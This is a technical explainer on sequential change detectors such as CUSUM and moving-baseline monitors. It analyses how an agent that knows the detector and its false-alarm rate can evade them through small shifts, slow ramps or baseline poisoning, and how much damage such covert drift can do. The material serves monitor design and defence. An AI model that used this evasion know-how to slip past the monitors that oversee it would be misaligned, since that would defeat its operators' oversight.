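# Slow drift as a way to evade sequential change detectors

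## What a change detector does and three ways slow change can escape it

A sequential change detector is a rule that reads a stream of observations one at a time and, after each one, either raises an alarm or waits for the next. An alarm means that the process producing the observations seems to have changed. The first such rules came from factory quality control, where engineers wanted to notice machines going out of adjustment. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) lists newer uses in power networks, internet traffic, epidemic surveillance and seismology.

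In most of these uses, the change is an accident, such as a bearing wearing out or a power line failing, and does not depend on the detector. But if an agent causes the change, knows that a detector is running, and can choose the pace, it might make the change so slowly that the alarm never sounds or sounds too late to matter. Whether that works depends heavily on how the detector is built, as a very simple example shows.

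### One score per step

Suppose a process produces one score per step. In normal operation, the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This description of normal behaviour is the baseline. An operator can set it once (a fixed baseline), or the detector can keep re-estimating it from recent data (a moving baseline). At some step, called the change point, the mean moves to a new value m. Because the standard deviation is 1, m is the size of the shift, measured in standard deviations.

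An alarm before the change point is a false alarm. Any useful detector produces some eventually, so designers choose the average number of steps before one occurs when nothing has changed. This number is the mean time between false alarms, γ, which many textbooks call the average run length. The detection delay is the average number of steps between a real change and the alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens both the detection delay and the mean time between false alarms.

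The shortest possible delay depends on how much evidence each score carries. The evidence from a score x is the logarithm of the ratio of its likelihood under the new distribution to its likelihood under the baseline, which here equals mx − m²/2. Before the change, x averages 0, so the evidence averages −m²/2. After the change, x averages m, so the evidence averages m² − m²/2 = m²/2. This average evidence per score after the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new distribution from the baseline.

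A shift of 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.5 per step, and a shift of 0.1 gives 0.005, so an agent that moves a tenth as far leaves a hundredth of the evidence per step. No detector can fully make up for this, because when false alarms are rare, the shortest possible delay is roughly log γ divided by the KL divergence.

### How three detectors work

The simplest detector, called a Shewhart chart, compares each score with a threshold and raises an alarm if, for example, the score is more than 3 from zero. It is stateless, meaning it judges each observation alone, so it can miss a small shift that persists. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of university lecture slides, gives an example with ten samples from the baseline followed by ten whose mean has moved by 0.2. Each sample is an average of five draws, so the shift is about 0.45 after rescaling to standard deviation 1. The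 largest rescaled value after the shift is 2.90, so a chart with a threshold of 3 never raises an alarm.

The cumulative sum test, CUSUM, is stateful: it carries evidence forward. Simply adding up the scores would not do, because a plain sum of random scores wanders further and further from zero even when nothing has changed. CUSUM therefore subtracts a constant k, the slack, at each step, and resets to zero whenever the sum would turn negative:

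Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + xₙ − k), with C₀ = 0

The detector raises an alarm when Cₙ exceeds a threshold h. Under the baseline the increments average −k, so the sum stays near zero, and only a lasting shift larger than k gives it an upward trend. (Detecting downward shifts requires a mirror-image sum.) Operators usually set k to half the shift m they most want to catch, because dividing the evidence formula mx − m²/2 by m gives x − m/2. With k = m/2, the CUSUM therefore adds up exactly the evidence for a shift of m, divided by m.

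On Bourazas's data, with k = 0.25 and h = 5.597, the sum stands at 1.57 just before the shift and then goes to 3.40, 4.14 and 6.79, so the alarm comes at the third shifted sample. That was lucky. Those three values average about 2, where the shift alone would make them average 0.45. An approximation due to Siegmund, which the slides also give, is useful for checking such cases:

γ ≈ [exp(2k(h + 1.166)) − 2k(h + 1.166) − 1] / 2k²

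Replacing k with k − m in this formula gives the average delay for a shift of m. For the slides' example, the formula gives a false alarm about every 200 steps and an average delay of about 22 steps.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* makes a more systematic comparison by calculating the average number of steps to an alarm for a threshold at 3 and for a two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

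| Shift in the mean | Threshold at 3 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM gives fewer false alarms than the plain threshold and still detects a shift of 0.5 four times as fast. The plain threshold is better only for large jumps, so operators often run both.

A window detector summarises a recent block of data and a reference block, computes a distance between the summaries, and raises an alarm when the distance is larger than chance would explain. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of drift detection, lists the KL divergence among the common distances. In the running example, a detector can estimate this divergence as half the squared difference between the two block averages.

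Much then depends on where the reference block comes from. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the online retailer Trendyol, uses both main options. The fixed reference is data from before any drift. The moving reference is the block just before the current one, so the reference and current blocks move along the stream together.

### Too small for the noise or the slack

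An average of n scores fluctuates by about 1/√n. For a shift of 0.1 to be three standard deviations of that noise takes 900 scores, and a shift of 0.01 takes 90,000. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* points out that detecting smaller differences takes more data, without limit, so no detector can rule out missed changes. The survey accepts this partly because very mild drift usually does little harm. That is reasonable for accidental drift, but much less reassuring when an agent has chosen a mild drift on purpose and can keep it up for a long time.

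Small changes can escape detection even in large datasets. Pullu and colleagues injected artificial drift into a Trendyol table of 137.5 million rows. Under strong drift, their best test caught 80.4% of the affected blocks with 3.2% false positives. When they flipped the target value in only 0.29 to 0.57% of rows, neither of their two best tests could reliably tell drift from no drift.

Xie and colleagues show what happens when an operator responds by making the detector more sensitive. In their simulated stream the mean moves from 0 to 0.1 at step 500, a change that is invisible in a plot of the data. A CUSUM tuned to this shift, with a threshold of 2 in units of evidence, alarms 60 steps later. With a threshold of 1 it would have been quicker, but it raises a false alarm at step 112. (The 60 steps look lucky too: Siegmund's approximation gives an average delay of roughly 250.)

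The slack similarly hides small shifts, but only partly. With k = 0.5 and a shift of 0.25, the CUSUM still loses 0.25 per step on average, so an alarm needs a run of high scores, but the shift makes such runs more likely. Bourazas gives an average of 56 steps to the alarm, against 200 with no shift. The slack hides small shifts better when the operator demands fewer false alarms. By Siegmund's approximation, raising h from 3.502 to 5.071, which moves γ from 200 to 1,000, increases the delay for a shift of 1 from about 7 steps to about 10, and the delay for a shift of 0.25 from 56 to about 148.

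Detectors that don't use a formula for the baseline have the same blind spot. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (Flynn and Yoo, 2019) describes a detector that compares incoming data with stored reference samples and also subtracts a constant at each step. Its guarantees cover only changes beyond a certain distance from the reference distribution, and the constant determines that distance.

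### Forgotten by a window

Now suppose the baseline is fixed at 0 and a detector tests the scores in separate blocks of 100. The average of a block has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a lasting shift of 0.1 raises it by one standard deviation, which will rarely trip a three-sigma threshold. The same shift would raise the average of ten pooled blocks by more than three of its own standard deviations, but the detector starts afresh with each block and never pools them.

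*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its tests, which examine one window at a time, and recommends a CUSUM on the window statistic for drift that spreads over many windows. Longer windows are the other obvious fix, but *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that large windows may miss rapid drift, while small ones may not capture gradual change.

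### Absorbed by a moving baseline

A moving baseline adds a separate problem because it follows the scores. If a window has a mean of 0 and each of the next ten has a mean 0.1 higher than the one before, the last has a mean of 1. Adjacent windows differ by a KL divergence of only 0.1²/2 = 0.005, but the last window differs from the first by 1²/2 = 0.5, a hundred times as much.

The ten small divergences add up to only 0.05, because divergence grows with the square of the distance. Each is also hard to measure, because with 100 scores per window, chance alone produces an estimated divergence of 0.01 on average between two windows with identical means.

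A detector that compares neighbours in this way discards earlier evidence (forgetting) and lets its baseline follow the drift (absorption). Carrying evidence forward, as a CUSUM does, fixes only the forgetting. For example, a CUSUM might run on the scores minus a moving baseline, such as the average of the last 200 scores. If the mean climbs by 0.001 standard deviations per step, the baseline trails it by about 0.1 for as long as the climb lasts. After 1,000 steps the mean has moved by a full standard deviation, but the CUSUM's input is still shifted by only about 0.1, which is less than a typical slack.

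Some monitors in production use moving baselines. *MOSS* (2026) describes one for search and recommendation systems. It compares each run with the average of the last 7 days, and the 7-day average with a 30-day average. The second comparison is meant to catch erosion that no single run reveals, and it should catch much of it. But a decline that lasts well beyond 30 days lowers both averages, so if it is slow enough, the gap between them can stay small.

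*Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026) describes the same limit for an estimator that tracks its errors with a fast and a slow average. Drift that outlasts the slow average's memory, 20,000 steps by default, pulls both averages towards the same level. The paper's remedy is to update the slow average only while the fast one stays close to it, so the baseline stays at its old level during lasting drift. On a long stream with steady drift, this cut the late prediction error by a factor of up to 2.3. A baseline can follow drift without an adversary, but when an agent supplies data to shift it deliberately, this is called baseline poisoning.

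### A small lasting shift and a steady ramp

"Slow change" can mean a small shift that stays small or a ramp that keeps climbing. If the detector's baseline is fixed, a small shift can stay below the slack indefinitely, so that only chance sets off the alarm, while a ramp eventually exceeds any slack.

*Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*, Knoth's documentation for a statistics package, reproduces calculations that Gan published in 1992 for a CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 8. Multiplying the average time to the alarm by the ramp's slope gives the ramp's average level at the alarm.

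| Rise per step | Average steps to alarm | Average level at alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 475 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 187 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 52 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 1.5 |

Slower ramps run longer before the alarm, but the mean moves less in that time. At 0.001 per step the mean needs 250 steps to reach the slack, and on average the alarm comes before that, because smaller chance fluctuations are enough to trigger it as the mean rises. Even without drift, this CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 740 steps by Siegmund's approximation, so the slowest ramp's alarm after 475 steps is mostly a false alarm that the drift has brought forward.

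Knoth also reproduces figures from Zou and colleagues (2009) for three CUSUMs with about 1,730 steps between false alarms. A CUSUM with a slack of 0.25 takes 231 steps on average to catch a ramp of 0.001 per step, and one with a slack of 0.75 takes 317. For a ramp of 0.1 per step, the larger slack is faster, but only by about one step. Choosing a small slack to catch slow ramps therefore delays detection of fast ones only slightly.

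So an agent facing a fixed baseline must eventually stop climbing or trigger an alarm, while one facing a moving baseline may be able to keep climbing indefinitely. Operators still choose moving baselines because with a fixed one, innocent drift, such as a change of season, would also eventually trigger an alarm.

### What the agent knows, controls and wants

All the calculations above assume that the change follows a fixed course. An agent can choose its course to suit the detector, and how much this helps depends on what the agent knows. If it knows only γ, the false-alarm rate that the operator will tolerate, it has to plan against every detector that stays within that limit. Or it may know the baseline, the rule and the threshold. If it also sees every score, it can calculate the current value of Cₙ.

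How much of the data the agent controls matters as much. If it can shift the mean of the scores but not their noise, an unlucky run of noise could trigger an alarm at any step. An agent that can write the scores itself avoids this risk, so what matters is what it can do to the real process while the reported scores look normal. Other agents fall in between and control only some of the inputs. Xie and colleagues review work on sensor networks in which an adversary arbitrarily alters the observations of compromised sensors to delay detection. The detectors in that work raise an alarm only after several local CUSUMs cross their thresholds, or sum only the smallest CUSUMs, so that a few compromised sensors can't determine the result.

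Whether slow drift is useful also depends on the agent's goal. Someone who siphons off material cares about the total, and a shift of 0.1 held for 1,000 steps adds up to 100. Someone who wants a tank to overflow needs the level itself to get high, so a small lasting shift is useless. An agent that can do its damage in two steps has little reason to drift, since even the CUSUM in the first table takes 2.6 steps on average to catch a jump of three standard deviations.

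## Theorems on detection delay and false alarms

The delays given so far are for particular detectors. The shortest delay that any detector can achieve is more useful to an agent that knows only γ. Statisticians worked out this minimum between 1954 and 1986 for the simplest case, in which the scores are independent, the operator knows their distribution before and after the change, and the change is a single permanent jump whose size does not depend on the detector.

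### Which delay the theorems measure

E. S. Page published the CUSUM in 1954. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a review of later work in the field, describes the two averages Page used to judge it: the mean time between false alarms, and the mean detection delay when the change is present from the start. The second average doesn't account for changes that begin after the detector has been running for a while, as real changes usually do. By then, random variation may have raised the CUSUM partway to its threshold, in which case it will alarm sooner than it would from zero.

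Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, measured a detection rule by its largest average delay after a change, over every possible change point and every possible history of scores before it. The problem is then to find the rule that minimizes this worst-case delay among all rules whose mean time between false alarms is at least γ.

The CUSUM's worst-case delay is the same as its delay from a fresh start, because the sum cannot go below zero and the least favourable history leaves it at zero. Some other charts have histories that delay detection more than a fresh start does. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) examines a chart that runs a CUSUM on an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), a running average that gives older scores less weight. By chance this average can sink far below its target before the change,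 and an upward shift then has to make up the deficit. For any design of that chart, the paper finds a plain CUSUM with nearly the same delay from a fresh start and a shorter worst-case delay.

Some statisticians regard Lorden's criterion as too pessimistic. Pollak proposed a milder one in 1985, which keeps the worst change point but averages over the histories that have not yet set off an alarm. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, points out that Pollak's criterion assumes the timing of the change does not depend on the scores. If the chance of a change at each step may depend on everything observed so far, the worst case over all such mechanisms is exactly Lorden's criterion. Lorden's criterion therefore allows for an agent that watches every score and waits for the best moment to start, but not for one that chooses the size of the shift with γ in mind or varies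 the shift after starting. Moustakides also warns that simulations which place the change at an arbitrary step make the same assumption as Pollak's criterion, and so favour the tests that rely on it.

The same paper examines how much it helps an operator to know the moments at which a change could begin, as an engineer monitoring a building for earthquake damage does. In a continuous-time version of the problem, this knowledge reduces the detection delay by at most a constant that depends on the size of the shift and how often such moments occur. The reduction is large only when the moments are rare and the shift is big, so the knowledge helps little in detecting a small shift.

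### Where log γ comes from

Lorden proved that, as γ grows, the shortest possible worst-case delay approaches (log γ)/D, where D is the KL divergence, and that the CUSUM achieves this delay.

The CUSUM does this well because it is equivalent to starting a new test at every step. Each test adds up the evidence from its own starting point and raises an alarm if its total reaches a threshold h. The CUSUM's sum is the largest of these totals, or zero if they are all negative, so it raises an alarm as soon as any of the tests would. Under the baseline, the probability that a given test ever reaches h is at most e^−h, a bound that goes back to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. Only one new test starts per step, so false alarms come at least e^h steps apart on average, and h = log γ is high enough to meet the false-alarm limit. After a change, the test that started at the change point gains D per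 step on average, so it needs about log γ / D steps to reach the threshold.

No other rule does much better, for roughly the following reason. Suppose a rule usually alarms within n steps of a change. The evidence over those steps adds up to about nD, and data with that much evidence for a change also occur under the baseline, with a probability of about e^−nD. The rule would alarm on those data too. If nD is well below log γ, these false alarms occur more often than the limit allows.

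Pessimism about the history does not explain the result. As Xie and colleagues report, the same limit holds under Pollak's milder criterion.

Lorden's theorem concerns very large γ. Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that the CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay at every γ. The proof applies to a CUSUM that uses the true size of the shift, which for normal scores means a slack of half the shift. If such a CUSUM takes 600 steps on average to detect the shift in the worst case, no other rule can have a shorter worst-case delay without more frequent false alarms.

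### The delay for smaller and smaller shifts

Since D is m²/2 in the running example, Lorden's rule gives a delay of 2 log γ / m², so halving the shift roughly quadruples the delay. Requiring fewer false alarms lengthens it much less. Raising γ from 10,000 to 1 million increases log γ only from 9.2 to 13.8, which makes the delay about 50% longer.

The rule becomes unreliable when the shift is small and γ is not enormous. An approximation due to Khan works better there. It has two steps. The first is to solve

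(e^h − h − 1) / D = γ

for the threshold h, which is now in units of evidence. The delay is then

(e^−h + h − 1) / D.

For γ = 10,000 and a shift of 0.1, D is 0.005, so e^h − h − 1 must equal 50. This gives h = 4.01 and a delay of (0.02 + 3.01) / 0.005, or about 605 steps.

Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, calculated the same delays by solving integral equations numerically. Their results, which include shifts as small as 0.01, can be used to check the approximation.

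| Mean shift | Evidence per step (D) | Lorden's rule | Khan's approximation | Numerical solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 15 | 14.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,842 | 605 | 605 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 184,000 | 5,640 | 5,637 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000005 | 18 million | 9,370 | – |

Khan's approximation is very good for small shifts, and there is a proof of why. It neglects the amount by which the sum overshoots the threshold on its last step. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, show that this overshoot vanishes, and the formulas become exact, when the shift shrinks towards zero as γ grows. (Siegmund's approximation, with k set to m/2, is the same pair of formulas with a correction for overshoot in the threshold. The correction cancels when γ fixes the threshold, so both give the same delays.)

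Lorden's rule is so far off in the lower rows because it assumes a threshold of log γ, here 9.2. That threshold keeps false alarms rare enough for any shift, but it is far higher than necessary for small ones. The evidence in one score has a standard deviation of m, so when m is small the sum changes slowly and takes a long time to reach even a low threshold by chance. Moustakides and colleagues calculated that the threshold that gives γ = 10,000 is 7.4 for a shift of 1, 3.9 for a shift of 0.1 and 0.85 for a shift of 0.01.

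An operator who uses log γ anyway detects the change much later. With a threshold of 9.2 and a CUSUM built for a shift of 0.01, Khan's formulas give one false alarm in about 200 million steps, and a delay of 164,000 steps instead of 5,640. So for small shifts, Lorden's column is roughly the delay an operator gets by using the textbook threshold without checking the resulting false-alarm rate.

### Why the delay levels off near γ

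The best possible delay cannot be much longer than γ. A timer that sounds every γ steps, regardless of the data, respects the false-alarm limit and sounds within γ steps of any change, and the optimal rule must do at least as well. Ramtin and colleagues prove that, for normal scores, the delay approaches γ when the shift is small enough.

This ceiling gives the operator limited reassurance. With a shift of 0.001, alarms come every 9,370 steps on average, compared with every 10,000 when there is no shift, so an alarm is very weak evidence that anything has changed.

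A shift of 0.01 is not much easier to detect. If the change begins long after monitoring started, and the operator has restarted the detector after each false alarm, the timer takes 5,000 steps on average to sound after the change. Moustakides and colleagues calculated that the CUSUM takes 4,713. They also evaluated the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change points, whereas the CUSUM uses the largest. It takes only 3,961 steps in this situation, but 7,227 in the worst case, compared with 5,637 for the CUSUM. For a shift of 1, the two procedures are within one step of each other on both measures.

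The value of such an alarm therefore depends on how the operator responds. If every alarm leads to an inspection thorough enough to expose the agent, the operator will catch it, but inspecting whenever the timer went off would have caught it too. If the operator only looks back over recent scores for something unusual, they will probably conclude that this was another false alarm.

### A CUSUM built for the wrong shift

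The table above favours the defender because each row uses a CUSUM tuned to the exact shift that occurs, which operators rarely know. Siegmund's approximation gives the delays when the CUSUM is tuned to the wrong shift, again with γ = 10,000.

| Actual shift | Tuned correctly | Tuned to a shift of 1 | Tuned to a shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 42 |
| 0.1 | 605 | 2,820 | 605 |
| 0.01 | 5,640 | 8,780 | 6,400 |
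| 0.001 | 9,370 | 9,870 | 9,550 |

As with ramps, setting the slack too small adds less delay than setting it too large. Tuning for a small shift delays detection by 27 extra steps if the shift is large, compared with more than 2,200 extra steps when the detector is tuned for a large shift and the actual shift is 0.1. The 27-step delay matters only if a large shift can do serious harm in that time.

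The gap in delay between a correctly tuned CUSUM and a mistuned one widens quickly as the operator demands fewer false alarms (a larger γ). The delay grows only with log γ when the shift m is larger than the slack k, but roughly as γ to the power 1 − m/k when m is smaller. A CUSUM tuned to a shift of 1 has a slack of 0.5, so for a shift of 0.1 the exponent is 0.8. Raising γ from 10,000 to 1 million lengthens its delay from 2,820 steps to about 113,000, while the delay of the correctly tuned CUSUM grows from 605 steps to about 1,500.

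In Lorden's theorem, detection delay grows only logarithmically with the mean time between false alarms. An operator gets this logarithmic delay only if the slack is smaller than the actual shift. With a very low false-alarm rate and a slack chosen for large accidents, a lot of slow change can go undetected.

### Tests that estimate the shift

The generalized likelihood ratio test is the best known of several kinds of test that don't assume one size of shift. If the last n scores average a, the shift that fits them best is a, and the evidence for it is na²/2. The test computes this value for every n, back to the start of the data, and raises an alarm if the largest exceeds a threshold. It needs no slack, but the computation per step grows as the data accumulate.

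Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, review this test and its alternatives. Mixture tests average the likelihood ratio over many possible shifts, with weights the operator chooses in advance. The operator can also run several CUSUMs in parallel, each with a different slack. Adaptive CUSUMs keep re-estimating the current shift, usually with an EWMA, and adjust to it.

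To limit computation, practical versions of the likelihood ratio test search only the last w scores, so they again forget older evidence. After a shift of size m, a window of w scores contains wm²/2 of evidence on average. With w = 1,000 and a threshold of 9.2, only shifts above about 0.14 produce enough evidence on average to trigger an alarm. A smaller shift, however long it lasts, triggers one only when random variation in the scores makes up the difference.

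Xie, Moustakides and Xie propose a window-limited CUSUM that estimates the shift from the previous w scores, uses this estimate to calculate the evidence in the new score, and adds the result to an ordinary CUSUM. The window limits only the data used for the estimate, so the sum can carry evidence forward for much longer. They prove that the test attains Lorden's limit if the window grows with γ but more slowly than log γ. The likelihood ratio test, by contrast, needs a window at least as long as the detection delay.

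The theorem holds the shift fixed while γ grows, so it is a poor guide to small shifts at a realistic γ. For normal scores, an estimate of the shift from w scores has an average squared error of 1/w. After a shift of m, this error lowers the average evidence per step from m²/2 to m²/2 − 1/(2w), so the sum tends upwards only if w is greater than 1/m². For a shift of 0.1, w must be more than 100, and for a shift of 0.01, more than 10,000, whereas log γ is 9.2 when γ is 10,000.

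The right window length thus depends on the unknown shift, as the right slack did. The proposed parallel version runs several window lengths at once and can match the best of them without the operator having to specify it. An agent making a very small shift would still delay detection if even the longest window were too short.

### Comparisons of control charts

The theorems do not show how much the choice of chart matters at ordinary false-alarm rates. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Simultaneous Monitoring of Mean and Variance* (2025) compares charts that all give a false alarm about every 500 steps. In the cases below, the mean rises while the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.9. The last two columns show a likelihood ratio test on exponentially weighted data, with the weight of the newest score in brackets.

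| Shift in the mean | Two CUSUMs | Likelihood ratio | EWMA version (0.01) | EWMA version (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 92 and 171 | 91 | 76 | 161 |
| 0.5 | 31 and 37 | 34 | 39 | 47 |
| 1 | 11 and 10 | 11 | 17 | 12 |
| 2 | 4.1 and 3.6 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 3.9 |

A weight of 0.01 gives the chart a memory of roughly 100 scores, so it is the fastest method for the smallest shift and the slowest for the two largest. The plain likelihood ratio test's delay is never far from the shortest, which is the main reason to use it when the shift is unknown. These delays are a little shorter than a shift in the mean alone would produce because the spread also narrows, which accounts for about a quarter of the KL divergence in the first row.

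*The Case against Generally Weighted Moving Average (GWMA) Control Charts* (2021) finds a similar effect for ordinary EWMA charts. Of the three charts it tests against a shift of 0.5, the one with a weight of 0.152 detects the shift fastest and the one with a weight of 0.25 detects it slowest.

The slowest chart in the table takes a little over twice as long as the fastest to detect the smallest shift. Halving the shift from 0.5 to 0.25 multiplies the delay by two to almost five, depending on the chart. A better chart shortens the delay, but an agent can cancel the improvement by making a somewhat smaller shift.

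All of these are sudden shifts. For a steady ramp that rises by s per step, the evidence in the nth score is (sn)²/2, so the total after n steps is about s²n³/6. Setting this total equal to log γ gives a delay proportional to s^(−2/3), a rough counterpart of Lorden's rule. Halving the slope lengthens the delay by a factor of only 1.6, whereas halving a constant shift quadruples it. A ramp ten times slower should last about 4.6 times as long before the alarm and reach a bit less than half the height.

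A CUSUM with a fixed slack need not follow this rule exactly, but Gan's calculations come close to it. Each tenfold cut in the slope lengthened the average time to the alarm by a factor of about 3.5, except the last, where false alarms limited the factor to 2.5.

### When the baseline is uncertain too

The results above treat the baseline as known. Xie, Moustakides and Xie justify this by arguing that the estimation error is negligible with enough historical data, but small shifts require a lot of data. A mean estimated from 10,000 scores has a standard error of 0.01, so baseline error could easily cause a CUSUM designed to detect a shift of 0.01 to raise a false alarm, or to miss a real change that the error offsets.

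Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, fixes the required detection delay at one given post-change distribution and minimises the frequency of false alarms. Most research instead fixes the false-alarm rate at one known baseline and tries to minimise the delay for every possible change. Mei's approach suits an operator who can specify which level would be harmful but not exactly what is normal. Such an operator might equally well use a test that tolerates small shifts up to a stated limit.

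## Theorems about an adversary who knows the false-alarm limit

Lorden's theorem assumes that the size of the shift does not depend on γ. If an operator demands fewer false alarms, the shift stays the same and takes somewhat longer to detect. But an adversary who knows γ could respond to a stricter limit by making a smaller shift, and the delay would then grow much faster than log γ.

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, work out how much faster for a signal the operator observes continuously. Before the change, the signal is a Brownian motion, the continuous-time counterpart of a running sum of random scores. The change adds a steady drift μ, which corresponds to the shift m in the running example. The 2026 paper by Ramtin and colleagues extends the analysis to discrete time, where the scores are separate.

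Both papers let the distribution after the change depend on γ, the mean time between false alarms, and assume that it approaches the baseline as γ grows. The operator runs a CUSUM tuned to the actual shift, with a threshold that meets γ exactly. No detector with the same false-alarm limit has a shorter worst-case delay, so the results limit what any detector can do under these conditions.

The papers call an adversary covert if this shortest possible delay grows in proportion to γ. It can't grow any faster, as the timer in the previous section shows.

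This definition applies to a rule for choosing the shift as γ changes, not to a single shift. A rule that always led to detection after 1% of γ would count as covert, though most operators would be happy with that delay. Judging a particular monitor therefore also requires knowing what fraction of γ passes before detection, which the theorems provide.

### Three rates of growth

The results depend on γD, the mean time between false alarms (γ) multiplied by the KL divergence per step (D). This product is the average total evidence a change would produce over γ steps. Ramtin and colleagues distinguish three cases.

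| What happens to γD as γ grows | Shortest worst-case delay | Covert? |
|---|---|---|
| It grows without limit | about log(γD) / D | no |
| It approaches a constant | a fixed fraction of γ | yes |
| It shrinks to zero | about γ | yes |

The general theorem uses two KL divergences, that of the new distribution from the baseline and the reverse. For small changes in a normal or exponential distribution, the two are practically equal, and the table assumes that they are.

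The fraction in the middle row depends only on the constant, and Khan's formulas from the previous section give its value. The delay table in that section, where γ was 10,000, covers the whole range. As γD falls from 5,000 to 0.005 across the table's four shifts, the correctly tuned CUSUM's delay rises from 0.15% of γ to 6%, 56% and 94%.

Detection fails when γD is small because the scores contain too little evidence of the change. If γD is 0.5, all the scores from an average false-alarm interval typically provide half a unit of evidence in total. Evidence is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so the data are only about 1.6 times as likely under the change as under the baseline. That ratio is too small to justify an alarm, and no statistic computed from the same scores can add to the evidence.

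In the top row the adversary is not covert, but detection may still be slow. The continuous-time paper covers drifts that shrink as γ^−δ. For δ below ½ the delay is about 2(1 − 2δ) γ^(2δ) log γ, so with δ = ¼ it grows as √γ log γ. That is a vanishing fraction of γ, but far longer than the delay for a fixed shift, which grows as log γ.

These results all apply to very large γ, and some of the limits are approached slowly. For δ = 0.75, where the delay should approach γ, Ramtin and colleagues calculate a gap of 22% of the delay at γ = 100, 6.8% at 10,000 and 3.8% at 100,000. An operator with a particular γ should therefore use the full formulas instead of the limiting ones.

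### Why Lorden's rule fails

Lorden's rule gives a delay of (log γ)/D. If D is smaller than (log γ)/γ, this delay is longer than γ, but the timer ensures that the delay can't exceed γ. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't cover this adversary, because it holds D fixed as γ goes to infinity and the adversary changes D along with γ.

The error comes from setting the threshold at log γ, which means counting the CUSUM's tests, one started at every step, as γ separate chances of a false alarm. But when the shift is small, tests that start close together share nearly all their data, so their totals rise and fall together. A total takes roughly 1/D steps to move by one unit on average, so γ steps contain only about γD separate chances, and a threshold of log(γD) is high enough.

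This shortcut also fails once γD is around 1 or less. The discrete-time paper shows that as γD shrinks to zero, the correct threshold is about √(2γD), which also goes to zero. The CUSUM then raises an alarm at almost any upward fluctuation, because a higher threshold would make false alarms rarer than the operator asked for.

### The proof in discrete time

The argument is short in continuous time because a Brownian path has no jumps, so the CUSUM is exactly at its threshold when it raises the alarm. This makes Khan's two formulas, with D = μ²/2, exact for every γ and every drift. Ramtin and colleagues solve the false-alarm formula for the threshold, substitute the result into the delay formula and take limits.

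With separate scores, the sum usually overshoots the threshold by an amount that is hard to calculate. The discrete-time proof splits the CUSUM into a series of tests, each of which ends when the sum either falls back to zero or reaches h. By Wald's identity, the average number of steps in a test, multiplied by the average evidence per step, equals the average sum at the end. Without overshoot, every test would end exactly on a boundary, and the average sum would follow from the probability of ending on each one.

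A small shift usually keeps the overshoot small, because most scores then move the sum only a little. But normal scores have no upper limit, and an extreme enough one carries a lot of evidence however small the shift. Ramtin and colleagues therefore take the scores whose evidence exceeds a given level and consider the average excess. If this average goes to zero for all levels at once as the shift shrinks, so does the overshoot. Most of the paper's technical work is verifying this condition for normal scores whose mean, variance or both change, and for exponential scores, which often describe waiting times.

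One step of the proof is incomplete. A CUSUM that restarts at zero is already on the lower boundary of its next test, which turns the formula into 0/0. The paper avoids this by placing the boundary slightly below zero and letting it approach zero, but it exchanges this limit with the limit of large γ without showing that the order doesn't matter. There is little doubt about the result, since the numerical solutions in the previous section agree closely with the formulas for small shifts.

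For a fixed shift, the overshoot does not vanish as γ grows, so the discrete-time theorem complements Lorden's but does not include it as a special case. The continuous-time formulas cover both fixed and shrinking shifts.

### What rarer false alarms cost

A long delay matters only if the adversary does harm in the meantime. Ramtin and colleagues measure the harm per step as D^ρ, where D is the KL divergence and ρ is between 0 and 1, and multiply it by the delay to get the total damage. They prove that the total damage is at most of order γ^(1−ρ), and that it reaches this order when γD stays roughly constant.

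The adversary does less total harm if γD shrinks to zero or grows without limit. In the first case, the adversary already has nearly the whole interval γ, so making the shift smaller only reduces the harm per step. In the second, each step does more harm, but the detection delay falls almost in proportion to 1/D, which more than cancels the gain.

The case ρ = ½ is the easiest to interpret. For normal scores D is m²/2, so √D is proportional to the shift m, and total damage is proportional to the shift multiplied by the time it lasts. This measure fits an adversary who diverts a small amount at each step and cares about the sum. Total damage then grows at most as √γ. The continuous-time paper defines damage directly as drift times delay and reaches the same result.

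An operator can also use the bound to see how much more damage is possible when false alarms become rarer. The table shows how the largest possible damage grows when γ increases a hundredfold.

| ρ | Increase in the damage bound |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold |
| 0.75 | 3.2-fold |

Against a fixed shift, raising γ from 10,000 to 1 million lengthens Lorden's delay by only about half, and the damage grows by the same proportion. An operator who wants fewer false alarms and is concerned only with accidents can therefore raise γ with relatively little added damage. If an adversary may know γ, the same increase can multiply the possible loss by ten.

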